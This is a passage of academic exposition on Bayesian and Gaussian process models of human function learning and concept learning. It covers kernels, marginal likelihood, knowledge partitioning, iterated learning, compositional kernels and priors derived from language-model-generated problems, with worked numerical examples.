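$$\mu(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^{T}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{T}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

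where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix in the middle prevents double counting. Two observations at nearly the same input carry little more information than one, and the inverse reduces their weight accordingly. The variance starts at what the learner would have thought with no data, $k(x_*,x_*)$, and subtracts whatever the observations have settled. It doesn't contain $\mathbf{y}$. For a fixed kernel, the learner's uncertainty depends on where the observations are and not on what they turned out to be.

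### Rules as similarity, and similarity as rules

Everything so far looks like the similarity account, with the kernel as the measure of similarity. The rule account starts with a learner who believes in an explicit rule, $f(x) = b_0 + b_1x$, but doesn't know the two weights. The learner's priors for the weights are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1. This is Bayesian linear regression, and three steps turn it into a Gaussian process.

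1. At any fixed inputs, each value of $f$ is a sum of the same two Gaussian weights multiplied by constants. Such sums are jointly Gaussian, so $f$ is a Gaussian process.
2. Both weights have mean 0, so $m(x) = 0$ everywhere.
3. The covariance is
$$E[(b_0+b_1x)(b_0+b_1x')] = E[b_0^2] + (x+x')\,E[b_0b_1] + xx'\,E[b_1^2] = 1 + xx',$$
because the variances are 1 and the weights are independent.

A learner who fits straight lines therefore makes exactly the predictions of a learner who compares inputs with the kernel $1+xx'$. If the line has to pass through the origin, the kernel is just $xx'$. The same steps work for any weighted sum of fixed "basis functions" $\phi_j$, such as the powers of $x$ in Carroll's polynomials. If the weight on $\phi_j$ has variance $\lambda_j$, the kernel is

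$$k(x,x') = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\phi_j(x)\,\phi_j(x').$$

The conversion also runs backwards. Mercer's theorem, a result from 1909, lets one expand a kernel into a sum of this form, though the sum may have infinitely many terms. For the smooth kernel one can write such an expansion down by hand:

$$e^{-(x-x')^2/2} = e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{-x'^2/2}\,e^{xx'} = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{j!}\,\big(x^j e^{-x^2/2}\big)\big(x'^j e^{-x'^2/2}\big)$$

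The last step uses the power series for $e^{xx'}$. So a learner who only compares distances makes the same predictions as one who fits weights to the formulas $e^{-x^2/2}$, $xe^{-x^2/2}$, $x^2e^{-x^2/2}$ and so on, with the weights' prior variances starting at 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6 and continuing to shrink. Wu and colleagues compare this to splitting any colour into red, green and blue.

If two learners give the same answer to every question, no experiment that records only answers can tell them apart. The old dispute between rules and similarity therefore matters much less. According to Lucas and colleagues, many rule models are forms of Bayesian linear regression, and the associative part of ALM and EXAM does a kind of curve smoothing that a Gaussian process can also represent. The remaining question is which kernel people use, or equivalently, which rules they consider and how probable they think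 each one is.

This works only if "similarity" is used quite broadly, though. Under the kernel $xx'$, the outputs at any two positive inputs are perfectly correlated, so an input of 10 is as good a guide to 3 as an input of 4 is. Nobody in Shepard's tradition would have called that similarity. In a Gaussian process, the kernel determines which likenesses count, which was Goodman's question.

Griffiths and colleagues write that every prior on functions has a corresponding kernel and vice versa. This is right for the priors they discuss, in which the weights are Gaussian, but not for every prior. Suppose a learner is sure that the slope is either exactly 1 or exactly −1. This learner's beliefs have a covariance, but $f(1)$ can only be 1 or −1, so its distribution is not Gaussian and no single Gaussian process describes the beliefs. People do seem to hold beliefs somewhat like this, and the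 published model has to combine several Gaussian processes to express them.

### Three observations and two kernels

Suppose a learner has seen outputs of 1, 2 and 3 at inputs of 1, 2 and 3, with noise variance 0.01. Under the kernel $xx'$, the formula for the mean simplifies to an estimated slope times the new input, and the slope is

$$\frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{14}{14.01} \approx 0.9993.$$

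It falls just short of 1 because the prior pulls it slightly toward zero.

Under the smooth kernel there is a matrix to invert:

$$K+\sigma^2 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.607 & 0.135\\ 0.607 & 1.01 & 0.607\\ 0.135 & 0.607 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.773\\ -0.322\\ 3.060\end{pmatrix}$$

The kernel values between 4 and the three observed inputs are 0.011, 0.135 and 0.607. Multiplying each by the corresponding number on the right and adding the products gives the prediction at 4, which is 0.009 − 0.044 + 1.856 ≈ 1.82. The table gives the average predictions, with standard deviations (the square root of $v$) in brackets.

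| Kernel | At 2.5 | At 4 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $xx'$ | 2.50 (0.07) | 4.00 (0.11) | 9.99 (0.27) |
| $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ | 2.67 (0.16) | 1.82 (0.73) | 0.00 (1.00) |

Inside the observed range, the two kernels give nearly the same predictions. Beyond it, the linear kernel continues the line, while the smooth kernel's predictions return to the prior mean of zero, because by an input of 10 the observations are too far away to affect them. The smooth kernel's standard deviation at 10 is as large as it would be with no observations, which indicates that its prediction there is unreliable.

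Neither kernel alone is an adequate model of people, because people can learn curves that no straight line fits, and the students in DeLosh's experiment extrapolated instead of returning toward a default.

### How a learner weighs the kernels

A learner who is unsure which kernel is right can treat the kernels themselves as hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule to them. This requires the probability of the observed outputs under each kernel, averaged over all the functions that the kernel allows. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood, and for a Gaussian process with mean zero its logarithm is

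$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid k) = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^T(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12\log\left|K+\sigma^2I\right| \;-\; \tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term is lower when the outputs are surprising. The second is lower when the kernel allows many different patterns of output, because each pattern then has less prior probability. The third depends only on the number of observations.

Under the linear kernel, the terms for the three observations above are −0.50, 3.29 and −2.76, which add up to 0.03. Under the smooth kernel, they are −4.65, 0.50 and −2.76, which add up to −6.91. The difference is 6.94, and $e^{6.94}$ is about 1,030, so the data are about 1,030 times as likely under the linear kernel as under the smooth one.

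The smooth kernel loses even when it is scaled to allow for larger outputs. Under the original kernel, outputs usually stay within a unit or two of zero, which makes a 3 surprising. Multiplying the kernel by 9 makes outputs three times as large typical. This removes most of the surprise, giving a first term of −0.52, but the second term drops to −2.77 and the linear kernel still wins by more than 400 to 1. The scaled prior fits the data well, but it is penalized for being flexible enough to fit many other data sets too.

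The preference depends on the data. If the third output had been 1 instead of 3, no line through the origin would have fit the points closely, and the odds would have favoured the original smooth kernel by roughly $10^{29}$ to 1.

The learner then multiplies these odds by the prior odds and averages the predictions, weighted by the resulting probabilities. With equal priors, the linear kernel has a probability of 0.999 and the prediction at 4 is 4.00. A learner who started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of smooth curves would finish close to even and predict about 2.93. The learner therefore uses a rule when the data seem to follow one and otherwise relies on nearby examples, without needing a separate mechanism for deciding when to switch.

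### The published model and how well it fits

The published model uses four kinds of function: rising lines, falling lines, quadratics, and smooth curves of no particular form. Rising and falling lines have the same sort of kernel but different means, which are $y = x$ and $y = 1-x$ on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2008, Griffiths and colleagues gave each kind of function a prior probability. In 2015, Lucas and colleagues replaced these with weights of 8, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which the table converts to probabilities.

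| Kind of function | 2008 prior | 2015 weight | 2015 prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.50 | 8 | 0.878 |
| Falling line | 0.40 | 1 | 0.110 |
| Quadratic | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Smooth curve | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Both sets put the four kinds in the order in which people find them easy to learn.

Lucas and colleagues first tested whether the model made larger errors on the tasks that people found harder. Across the 13 learning tasks, the errors of Model 3, their most elaborate version, correlated with people's errors at 0.93, compared with 0.83 for ALM. But the smooth kernel alone also reached 0.93, as did an earlier hybrid of rules and association, so this test provides little evidence about which kernels people use.

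Extrapolation distinguishes the models better. The next table shows how closely each model's predictions outside the trained range correlated with the average answers of DeLosh's students. "Model 1" is any version that assumes a single relationship between input and output, while Models 2 and 3 allow several.

| Model | Linear | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAM | .999 | .997 | .961 |
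| Model 1, lines only | .996 | .972 | .277 |
| Model 1, smooth curves only | .996 | .989 | .921 |
| Model 1, all four kinds | .996 | .971 | .513 |
| Model 2 | .996 | .981 | .955 |
| Model 3 | .996 | .982 | .957 |

EXAM performs best in every column, but it was tuned separately for each function, whereas each Gaussian process version used one setting for all three. That setting was also chosen using the data. For Models 2 and 3, Lucas and colleagues tried 40 combinations of noise, smoothness and readiness to assume a new relationship, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with people's answers across the difficulty and extrapolation results.

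The first two columns are nearly useless for comparing models. Correlation doesn't measure whether answers are too high or too steep overall, so on the linear function any model that predicts a rising line will score close to 1, even if it doesn't reproduce the students' habit of answering too low. Even the version limited to straight lines gets .972 on the exponential. That leaves the quadratic, where the full single-relationship model does badly, with a correlation of only .513. Lucas and colleagues are therefore generous in describing its predictions as corresponding closely with human judgments.

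The 2008 version of that model, with the same four kinds of function, had scored .877. Between the two papers, the prior for quadratics fell from 0.09 to 0.011. That change probably explains much of the difference in scores, though some other settings also changed and may have contributed. A model with such a strong prior for linear relationships will sometimes keep fitting a straight line to data that curve.

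### When one function is not enough

Models 2 and 3 exist because people sometimes answer as though two relationships were true at once. Psychologists call this knowledge partitioning. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke describe it in *Population of Linear Experts* (2004) as knowledge that a person keeps in separate parcels, which may contradict each other.

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict how bush fires would spread, and reported striking errors even though the physics is well understood. In a later experiment that Lucas and colleagues describe, people learned two different relationships between wind, slope and the speed of a fire. They used one or the other depending on whether the fire was labeled an ordinary forest fire or a "back burn", which firefighters light to limit a larger fire. The label changed their predictions even when the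 wind and slope were the same.

The 2004 experiments, including the one with a gap between two parallel lines, removed the labels. Suppose the lower line would give 30 for some input in the gap and the upper line would give 70. A person who answers 30 on some trials and 70 on others, as many did, is being sensible if there are two relationships. But a single function has to pass from one line to the other. If it does so smoothly, its best estimate in the middle of the gap is about 50, which fits neither relationship. Averaging over the four kinds of function doesn't solve this, because each kind still fits one function to all the points.

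Lucas and colleagues' solution is to let the learner infer how many relationships there are and which points belong to each. In Model 2, a new point joins an existing relationship with a probability that grows with the number of points already in it. If relationship $r$ has $n_r$ of the $N$ points so far, then

$$P(\text{join } r) = \frac{n_r}{N+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{start a new one}) = \frac{\alpha}{N+\alpha}.$$

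For example, if ten points are split into groups of seven and three and $\alpha = 1$, the next point joins the larger group with probability 7/11, joins the smaller with probability 3/11, and starts a new relationship with probability 1/11. With $\alpha = 10$, these probabilities become 7/20, 3/20 and 10/20. The learner then revises them according to how well each relationship predicts the point. Model 3 also makes points with similar inputs more likely to share a relationship. Each relationship has its own Gaussian process, so the overall prediction can have several peaks.

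Both models predicted several relationships in all three of the 2004 experiments. Model 1 followed the general trend in the first experiment but couldn't produce the separate peaks in the other two. The comparison used only 12 people, four from each experiment, because the full data were no longer available. It also relied on plots, with no measure of fit for each person. The comparison still shows that some mixture is necessary, as *Population of Linear Experts* had already suggested with its several-line model.

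The mixture also improved the fit to the quadratic from .513 to above .95. A plausible reason is that a curve with a peak in the middle resembles a rising line followed by a falling one. A learner who splits it that way will extend a straight line at each end and overestimate at both, as the students did.

### What chains of learners reveal about the prior

The weights of 8 on rising lines and 1 on falling lines come from an experiment that Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky published in 2007. They used iterated learning, in which one person's answers become the next person's training data. Each student saw 50 pairs of bar lengths, then gave answers for 50 inputs without feedback, and those inputs and answers trained the next student. None of the students knew that anyone else would learn from them. There were 32 chains of nine students. Eight chains began with a rising line, eight with a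 falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs.

Within a few steps, most chains had turned into a rising line, including chains that began with random pairs. At the end, 28 of the 32 chains showed a rising line, three showed a falling line, and one hadn't settled. The falling line lasted longer than the U shape. Lucas and colleagues point out that some chains showed a rising and a falling line together at some stages.

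The method relies on a theorem. If all the learners share a prior, follow Bayes' rule and choose each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior, then in the long run each hypothesis appears in the chain with a frequency equal to its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

A toy case shows how. Let the prior be 0.8 for "rising" and 0.2 for "falling", and let each learner pass on a single noisy sign of the hypothesis they chose, which is right 90 percent of the time. A learner who receives a "falling" sign gives "rising" a posterior of

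$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

After a "rising" sign, the posterior probability of "rising" is 0.97. If the chain begins with a "falling" sign, the first learner chooses "rising" with probability 0.31, the second with 0.54, the third with 0.66 and the ninth with 0.797. The starting sign has less influence on each successive learner because each link loses a little information, and the prior replaces what was lost.

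But the theorem depends on how people choose. If the learners in the toy case always pick the more probable hypothesis, they will believe whichever sign they get. The chain will then spend half its time on each hypothesis, and an experimenter would wrongly infer a prior of 0.5. If the signs were right only 75 percent of the time, the same learners would choose "rising" whatever they saw, and the inferred prior would be 1. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, prove more generally that for learners of this kind the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information passes between generations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* adds that biases in producing an answer shape the outcome along with biases in learning. For example, someone who habitually matches a long bar with a tall one would push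 a chain toward rising lines without believing anything about functions.

The experiment is good evidence that people lean heavily toward rising lines, but weaker evidence for any particular ratio of rising to falling lines. Eight of the 28 chains that ended on a rising line had also started on one, and two of the three that ended on a falling line had started on a falling line. Nine steps may have been too few to remove the influence of where a chain started.

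Model 3, run through the same chains, kept rising lines stable and drifted toward them from every other start. It moved away from falling lines more slowly than from U shapes, and it took longer than people to reach rising lines. The drift toward rising lines isn't an independent success, because the 8-to-1 weight came from these same chains. The intermediate stages with two overlapping lines are more impressive, because nobody built them in by hand and EXAM can't produce them.

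### The objection that a flexible prior can fit anything

Critics can also raise the usual objection to freely chosen priors against Gaussian processes. In the worked example, doubling the smooth kernel's length-scale raises its prediction at an input of 4 from 1.82 to 3.08. A modeller can also adjust the heights, the noise and the list of kernels.

Some details of the 2015 paper support the critic. Lucas and colleagues set Model 3's noise variance to 0.01 and $\alpha$ to 1 for the difficulty and extrapolation results, but changed them to 0.001 and 10 for knowledge partitioning and iterated learning. The model also can't learn cycles, which people can learn with effort. Lucas and colleagues propose adding a periodic kernel with a low weight, which would probably work but is an easy repair to make after the fact.

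Lucas and colleagues reply that their model describes the problem people face and what a good solution looks like, not the mental steps people take. They borrow this distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who called these the computational and algorithmic levels. On this view, EXAM doesn't compete with their model, because people might approximate the ideal solution by doing roughly what EXAM does. A model of the steps could well fit better, since it would also capture the quirks of the method.

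That reply answers the objection that people don't invert matrices in their heads, but it is a poor answer to the critic because it removes one way the model could have been shown wrong. If a better fit by EXAM doesn't count against the Gaussian process, some other result has to be able to. The reply also leaves the role of memory unclear. The model stores every training pair perfectly and people don't, and Lucas and colleagues admit that some of their settings, such as high noise, may be standing in for forgetting.

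Independent evidence supports the model's prior. Brehmer found in 1974 that people say linear relationships are much more common than nonlinear ones, and that they tend to produce linear relationships when asked for one without any data. The ordering of the model's weights agrees with this. Ideally one would count how often each kind of function occurs in the world, but Lucas and colleagues doubt that this is possible, because the count would depend on which quantities people notice and on the biases of whoever did the counting.

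Jagadish and colleagues attempted something close to it by taking their prior from realistic prediction problems written by language models, without using people's answers in experiments. Their model reproduced a human tendency, which Peter Kwantes and Andrew Neal had reported in 2006, to extrapolate as if an input of zero should give an output of zero. It also came closer than the comparison model to people's individual answers on the scatter-plot task, for both interpolation and extrapolation. The worry about the census remains, because language models learn from text that people wrote and may have picked up people's ideas about which relationships are worth describing. Still, the prior mostly matched people's answers, although a prior obtained this way could have failed to.

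## Where people's expectations about functions come from

The Gaussian process model of function learning needs a prior, and Lucas and colleagues chose theirs partly by hand. Other researchers have tried to find a better-justified prior by inferring it from people's answers, building it from a few reusable parts, or deriving it from the relationships people meet in everyday life.

### Recovering a kernel from people's answers

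In *The Human Kernel* (2015), Wilson, Dann and colleagues asked many people to extend the same data, then looked for the kernel that would make their answers likely. This reversed the usual procedure of choosing a kernel and checking it against people's answers.

A kernel says how outputs vary together, so recovering one takes several sets of answers. Suppose four people extend the same curve and give these values:

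| Person | At 8 | At 9 | At 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Each column averages 10. To find the covariance between two columns, we multiply each person's deviations from 10 and average the products. The covariance is 3 between the answers at 8 and 9, and 0 between those at 8 and 15. We need more than one person's answers to see that people who guess high at 8 also tend to guess high at 9, but that their guesses at 8 don't predict their guesses at 15.

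These covariances describe what people believe after seeing the data. To get back to the prior, Wilson and colleagues look for the kernel $k$ that maximizes

$$\prod_{j} p\big(\mathbf{y}_*^{(j)} \mid \mathbf{y}, k\big),$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the data everyone saw and $\mathbf{y}_*^{(j)}$ is person $j$'s extrapolation. They tried this first on artificial learners whose kernel they knew. From a single extrapolation the method found only the short-range part of the kernel, while 20 were enough to recover the long-range part too.

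The method treats different people's answers as random samples from one shared posterior. Wilson and colleagues admit that this isn't entirely correct, since people have different biases. If people disagree but are each quite sure, the method would count the spread in their answers as uncertainty that they all share.

In one experiment, 20 people extended a series of functions drawn from a "heavy-tailed" kernel, whose correlations fade slowly with distance. The kernel $1/(1+d^2/2)$, for example, gives 0.67 at a distance of one unit and 0.18 at three, where the smooth kernel of the previous section gives 0.61 and 0.01. People answered as though the correlations reached even further than they did, which helps to explain why they extrapolate where the smooth kernel has already returned to its default. The last function repeated the first, and by then people's answers varied less and were closer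 to the function's true scale, so the kernel recovered from their answers had changed within a single session.

Wilson and colleagues also asked 40 people to extend a sawtooth and a staircase, which standard kernels handle badly because of the sudden jumps. Some people continued the patterns, and the covariances of their answers were enough to generate new extrapolations that look like theirs. But the researchers first sorted the answers into groups, and for the staircase they based the groups partly on how long people took and how much their lines varied. The staircase kernel therefore describes only the people whose answers looked reasonable. It is also just a table of covariances for those inputs, so it can't predict what the same people would do with a different pattern.

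### A preference for smooth curves

The same paper tests how much people favour simple explanations. People saw five points from a smooth random function and ranked seven curves through them. One curve was the true function, and another used the length-scale with the highest marginal likelihood (the measure from the previous section, which already penalizes flexibility). Of the other five, two were smoother than this second curve and three were wigglier. Across 200 rankings, the curve with the highest marginal likelihood came first 37 percent of the time. The true function and the two smoother curves each came first between 15 and 18 percent of the time, and the wigglier ones rarely did. One of the smoother curves ranked last of the seven by marginal likelihood.

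People therefore penalize a curve less for being too simple than the marginal likelihood does. This is a strong preference for simplicity, because Wilson and colleagues show that choosing a length-scale by marginal likelihood already tends to give curves smoother than the true function.

Smoothness also affects which functions people think they could predict. Gaussian process theory has a formula for this. For a family of kernels with smoothness $s$, where 1 is very jagged and larger values are smoother, the expected squared error after $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$ eventually shrinks in proportion to

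$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{1-\frac{1}{2s}}.$$

With 20 observations, a jagged function ($s=1$) with noise variance 0.05 gives $0.0025^{1/2} = 0.05$. A smooth function ($s=3$) with four times the noise variance gives $0.01^{5/6} \approx 0.02$. If we ignore constants that differ between kernels, the smooth function is easier to predict, even though its observations are noisier.

Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions*, asked 47 people to rate how well they could predict a new point on each of 50 scatter plots. The ratings correlated with smoothness at 0.36 and with noise at −0.24. The relative strength of these correlations depends partly on how much the experimenters varied smoothness and noise, so smoothness may not have the stronger correlation in other sets of plots.

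People's ratings hardly depended on the number of points (a correlation of 0.06), even though in the formula, having five times as many observations helps exactly as much as cutting the noise to one fifth. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people who see only a few points may imagine a smoother function than the one that produced them, which would fit the preference that Wilson and colleagues found. The formula's predicted error correlated with the ratings at only −0.34, so much of what makes a function look predictable remains unexplained.

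In other tasks people seem to expect less smoothness than there is. Schulz describes experiments in which people searched for high rewards on a grid where nearby squares gave similar rewards. The length-scales that best fitted their choices were shorter than the true ones, so people generalized too narrowly. His simulations showed that this is often a good policy, because a searcher who generalizes too widely rules out good options and doesn't recover. People may well have one set of expectations and apply it more cautiously when a wrong guess has consequences, but a kernel recovered from drawings would still have predicted their searches badly.

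### Building patterns from parts

A recovered kernel describes people's expectations but doesn't explain how they could have expectations about so many patterns. One explanation is that people combine a few simple patterns. Kernels can represent such combinations, because adding or multiplying two valid kernels gives another valid kernel.

Adding kernels corresponds to adding functions. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent Gaussian processes with kernels $k_1$ and $k_2$, then $f_1+f_2$ has the kernel $k_1+k_2$. *Communicating Compositional Patterns* gives the example of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which rises overall while going up and down with the seasons. A linear kernel describes the rise, and adding a periodic kernel accounts for the seasonal cycle.

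If we multiply the kernels instead, two outputs are strongly related only if both kernels relate them. For example, we could model monthly data by multiplying the periodic kernel $e^{-2\sin^2(\pi d/12)}$ by the smooth kernel $e^{-d^2/1152}$, where $d$ is the number of months between two observations.

| Months apart | Periodic | Smooth | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
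| 120 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the periodic kernel alone, this January predicts every later January perfectly. The product lets the seasonal pattern change shape slowly, so this January is a good guide to next January but no guide to the one ten years away.

In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016) built a small grammar on this idea from linear, smooth and periodic kernels. It allows any sum or product that uses each of them at most once, which makes 14 kernels. They compared the grammar with the smooth kernel alone and with a "spectral mixture", a kernel that has no separate parts but can imitate any pattern of correlations that depends only on the distance between inputs.

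In the simplest experiment, 52 people saw a curve with three possible continuations and picked the best. They chose the grammar's continuation 69 percent of the time, the spectral mixture's 17 percent and the smooth kernel's 14 percent. But the curves came from the grammar, so its continuation was usually the most accurate, and people may just have been good at the task. A second version removed this advantage by drawing the curves from the spectral mixture. In that version, 65 new participants chose between the grammar's continuation and the spectral mixture's, and they still preferred the grammar's, by 68 percent to 32. This is the better evidence, because people preferred the grammar's continuation even though the spectral mixture had produced the curves.

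The researchers then used real data without labels: airline passengers, carbon dioxide at a volcano, Google searches for the band Wham! and gym memberships. On each trial, people kept their current continuation or switched to a new one. They tended to settle more often on the continuations of kernels that accounted better for the data, with a correlation of 0.83. For these series, the researchers had replaced the periodic kernel with a product like the one in the table, because real cycles rarely repeat exactly.

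People also drew curves through clouds of points, including across two stretches with no points. The table shows the average distance between the 36 participants' drawings and each kernel's predictions.

| Kernel | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 58.3 | 83.9 |
| Smooth only | 55.8 | 97.9 |
| Spectral mixture | 87.0 | 110.5 |

The smooth kernel does as well as the grammar between the points but worse beyond them. However, the grammar also generated these clouds of points, so the evidence from the drawings has the same weakness as the 69 percent figure.

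The fuller article from 2017, *Compositional Inductive Biases in Function Learning*, also reports that people found curves from the grammar easier to remember than other curves, and gave lower estimates of the number of dots on them. Neither task involves prediction, so the parts seem to matter for how people perceive a curve as well as for how they extend it.

Three kernels are probably too few, as Schulz and colleagues say. None of them has sudden jumps, so the grammar can only approximate the staircase patterns that some people continued in Wilson and colleagues' study. Adding a kernel for every pattern people know would raise the old objection to rule models, that the theorist decides what they contain.

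### Learning what to expect

If people learn their prior from experience, new experience should be able to change it. Li, Callaway and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning to Learn Functions* by giving two groups different functions to practise on and then showing both groups the same data.

In each of three experiments, people saw a few points on a graph and predicted the height of the function at one other place. They did this for ten functions with feedback and then for four or five without. In the experiment on slopes, 105 people practised on functions that generally rose or generally fell. The test graphs showed only one point each, which is not enough to determine a slope. People who had practised on rising functions predicted lower values to the left of the point and higher values to the right than people who had practised on falling ones.

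In another experiment, two groups practised on functions of the same shapes, but one group's functions were 50 units higher. Practice raised the high group's later answers by about 7 units, so people adjusted their expectations but relied mostly on the points they were shown. In the last experiment, 100 people practised on either wiggly or smooth functions. When predicting away from the data, those who had seen wiggly functions tended to return to the average height, while those who had seen smooth ones continued the curve.

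Li and colleagues model this by applying Bayes' rule to beliefs about what kind of function is common, which psychologists call overhypotheses. Suppose a learner considers two possibilities, that 80 percent of functions rise or that only 20 percent do, and begins with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first. The probability that the next function rises is then 0.77. Each falling function is four times as likely under the second possibility, so three of them multiply the odds for it by $4^3 = 64$. The odds become 64 to 20 in favour of the second, and the probability that the next function rises drops to 0.34. For a learner who began with even odds, it would drop to 0.21.

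The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for the model. For slopes, the version of the model that best fitted people's average answers predicts a flat line through the single point, so it predicts no difference between the groups. A simple heuristic did slightly better than this version. For smoothness, however, the model clearly beat the heuristics that Li and colleagues tried.

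Seeing ten graphs can therefore change what people expect, at least for the next few minutes. This makes it plausible that people prefer rising lines because most of the relationships they have encountered in their lives were rising, but it isn't direct evidence. Direct evidence would require finding out which relationships people encounter.

### A prior from 10,000 invented problems

Jagadish and colleagues asked a language model, Claude 2, to supply those relationships. They told it that they were psychologists planning a function learning experiment, and asked it to name pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight. They then asked for 20 numerical examples of each pair. This produced about 10,000 small problems. A linear formula fit best for 75 percent of them, an exponential one for 12 percent, a quadratic one for 7 percent and a periodic one for 6 percent. The lines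 mostly rose and passed close to zero. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of categories from the same line of work, explains that problems were invented because there are too few real datasets to train on.

The researchers trained a small neural network on these problems. It received the examples in a problem one at a time and predicted each output before it was given the answer, and training adjusted the network to make the true outputs more probable. After training, the network's connections no longer change, so it learns a new function only from the examples it is given. Its predictions come close to what Bayes' rule would give for a learner whose prior is the collection of training problems.

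They compared it with the same kind of network trained on functions sampled with Lucas's weights. They tested both networks on the scatter-plot drawing task from the first section, which 177 people had completed. Neither network had been trained on human answers.

| Training problems | Error, interpolation | Error, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model | .0171 | .0223 |
| Drawn with Lucas's weights | .0256 | .0424 |

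These are squared errors on a scale from −1 to 1, so beyond the data the first network was typically off by about 0.15 and the second by about 0.21.

The comparison is less demanding than it looks. The hidden functions were linear, quadratic or cubic, while under Lucas's weights about 99 percent of functions are straight lines. Those weights also came largely from experiments in which people saw one example at a time, and people follow curves much better when they can see all the points. A prior with more curves would probably have done better even if its problems were unrealistic. Jagadish and colleagues didn't test the compositional grammar on this task.

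### Can a language model stand in for the world?

Jagadish and colleagues checked their invented problems against 60 real datasets and found a similar mix of functions. But the real datasets had many inputs, and the researchers kept the one with the highest F-statistic, a measure of how well a straight line predicts the output, which favours linear relationships. Their quadratic formula, $ax^2+c$, also has its peak or trough at an input of zero, so curves that turn elsewhere had to count as another type of function. The real and invented problems may be alike, but this check would have made them look more alike than they are.

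The request itself is also a concern, because a language model trained on the psychology literature may respond to a psychologist planning an experiment by suggesting the kinds of function that psychologists use.

The world is also hard to separate from people's beliefs about it. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains of the kind described in the previous section with GPT-4 in place of people. The resulting priors for causes, proportions and everyday quantities broadly matched human ones. This supports the worry from the previous section that language models have picked up people's ideas, in which case the match with people's answers would be weak evidence about the environment.

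Two findings count against the simplest version of this worry. Jagadish and colleagues found that their trained network predicted people better than language models asked to do the tasks directly did. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, found that several language models' predictions were most probable under very jagged kernels, whereas people prefer smooth curves. Part of that result is an artefact, because jagged kernels spread their probability so widely that almost any prediction looks acceptable. After a correction, smoother kernels sometimes did better, though short length-scales still fit best. So a language model can write realistic problems about calories and weight without extending unlabelled numbers as people do.

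The invented problems are best seen as a sample of the relationships people write about. Those relationships may be close to what shapes people's expectations, since people learn much from one another, but the sample can't replace measurements of the world.

### Telling the three answers apart

The answers are partly compatible, though they make different predictions. People could learn their prior from the world and store it as reusable parts, and a recovered kernel would reflect both.

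If people have one stable kernel, a kernel recovered from their answers in one task should predict their answers in another. The changes within a session and the narrow generalization in search tasks already suggest that it often won't.

If people build complex patterns from simpler ones, practising the simple patterns should help them with the combinations. To test this, one group could practise on straight trends and repeating cycles separately, while another practises on the same number of unrelated curves. The first group should then be better at extending a rising cycle the first time they see one. If people only keep track of how often whole patterns occur, this practice would help them much less.

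If people's expectations about functions come from experience of the world, people with different experience should have different expectations. Someone who works with quantities that decline, such as drug levels in blood, should show a weaker preference for rising lines, even on unlabelled graphs. An easier test would be to train a network on artificial functions with the same mix of shapes as the realistic problems, including 75 percent linear. If it predicted people's drawings as well as the network of Jagadish and colleagues, the realistic problems would have contributed only their mix of shapes.

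## Concepts and new categories

A function gives an output for every input, whereas a concept only separates its members from everything else. The learner still has to go beyond the examples. Someone who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep" can't tell whether the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals, because all three meanings fit the example.

The most influential account of how people choose among possible meanings treats each one as a hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths gave its general form in 2001. They started with Shepard's idea that a learner is unsure how far a property extends, and broadened it to cover generalization from several examples, as well as concepts such as the prime numbers, which don't form a region on any map of similarity.

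### The number game

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* illustrates the account with a guessing game. A computer program accepts some whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept.

Each hypothesis $h$ is a set of numbers, the candidate "extension" of the concept. Suppose the examples are a random draw from the concept itself. If the concept has $|h|$ members, each of them comes up with probability $1/|h|$, so the likelihood of $n$ examples $X$ is

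$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n} \text{ if } h \text{ contains every example, and 0 otherwise.}$$

Under the size principle, narrower hypotheses that fit the data gain more support from each example than broader ones do, because they spread their probability over fewer possibilities.

"Powers of two" has six members (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), while "even numbers" has 50. The example 16 is therefore 50/6, or about 8, times as likely under "powers of two". For the four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800. "Even numbers" is still possible, but four random even numbers are very unlikely to all be powers of two.

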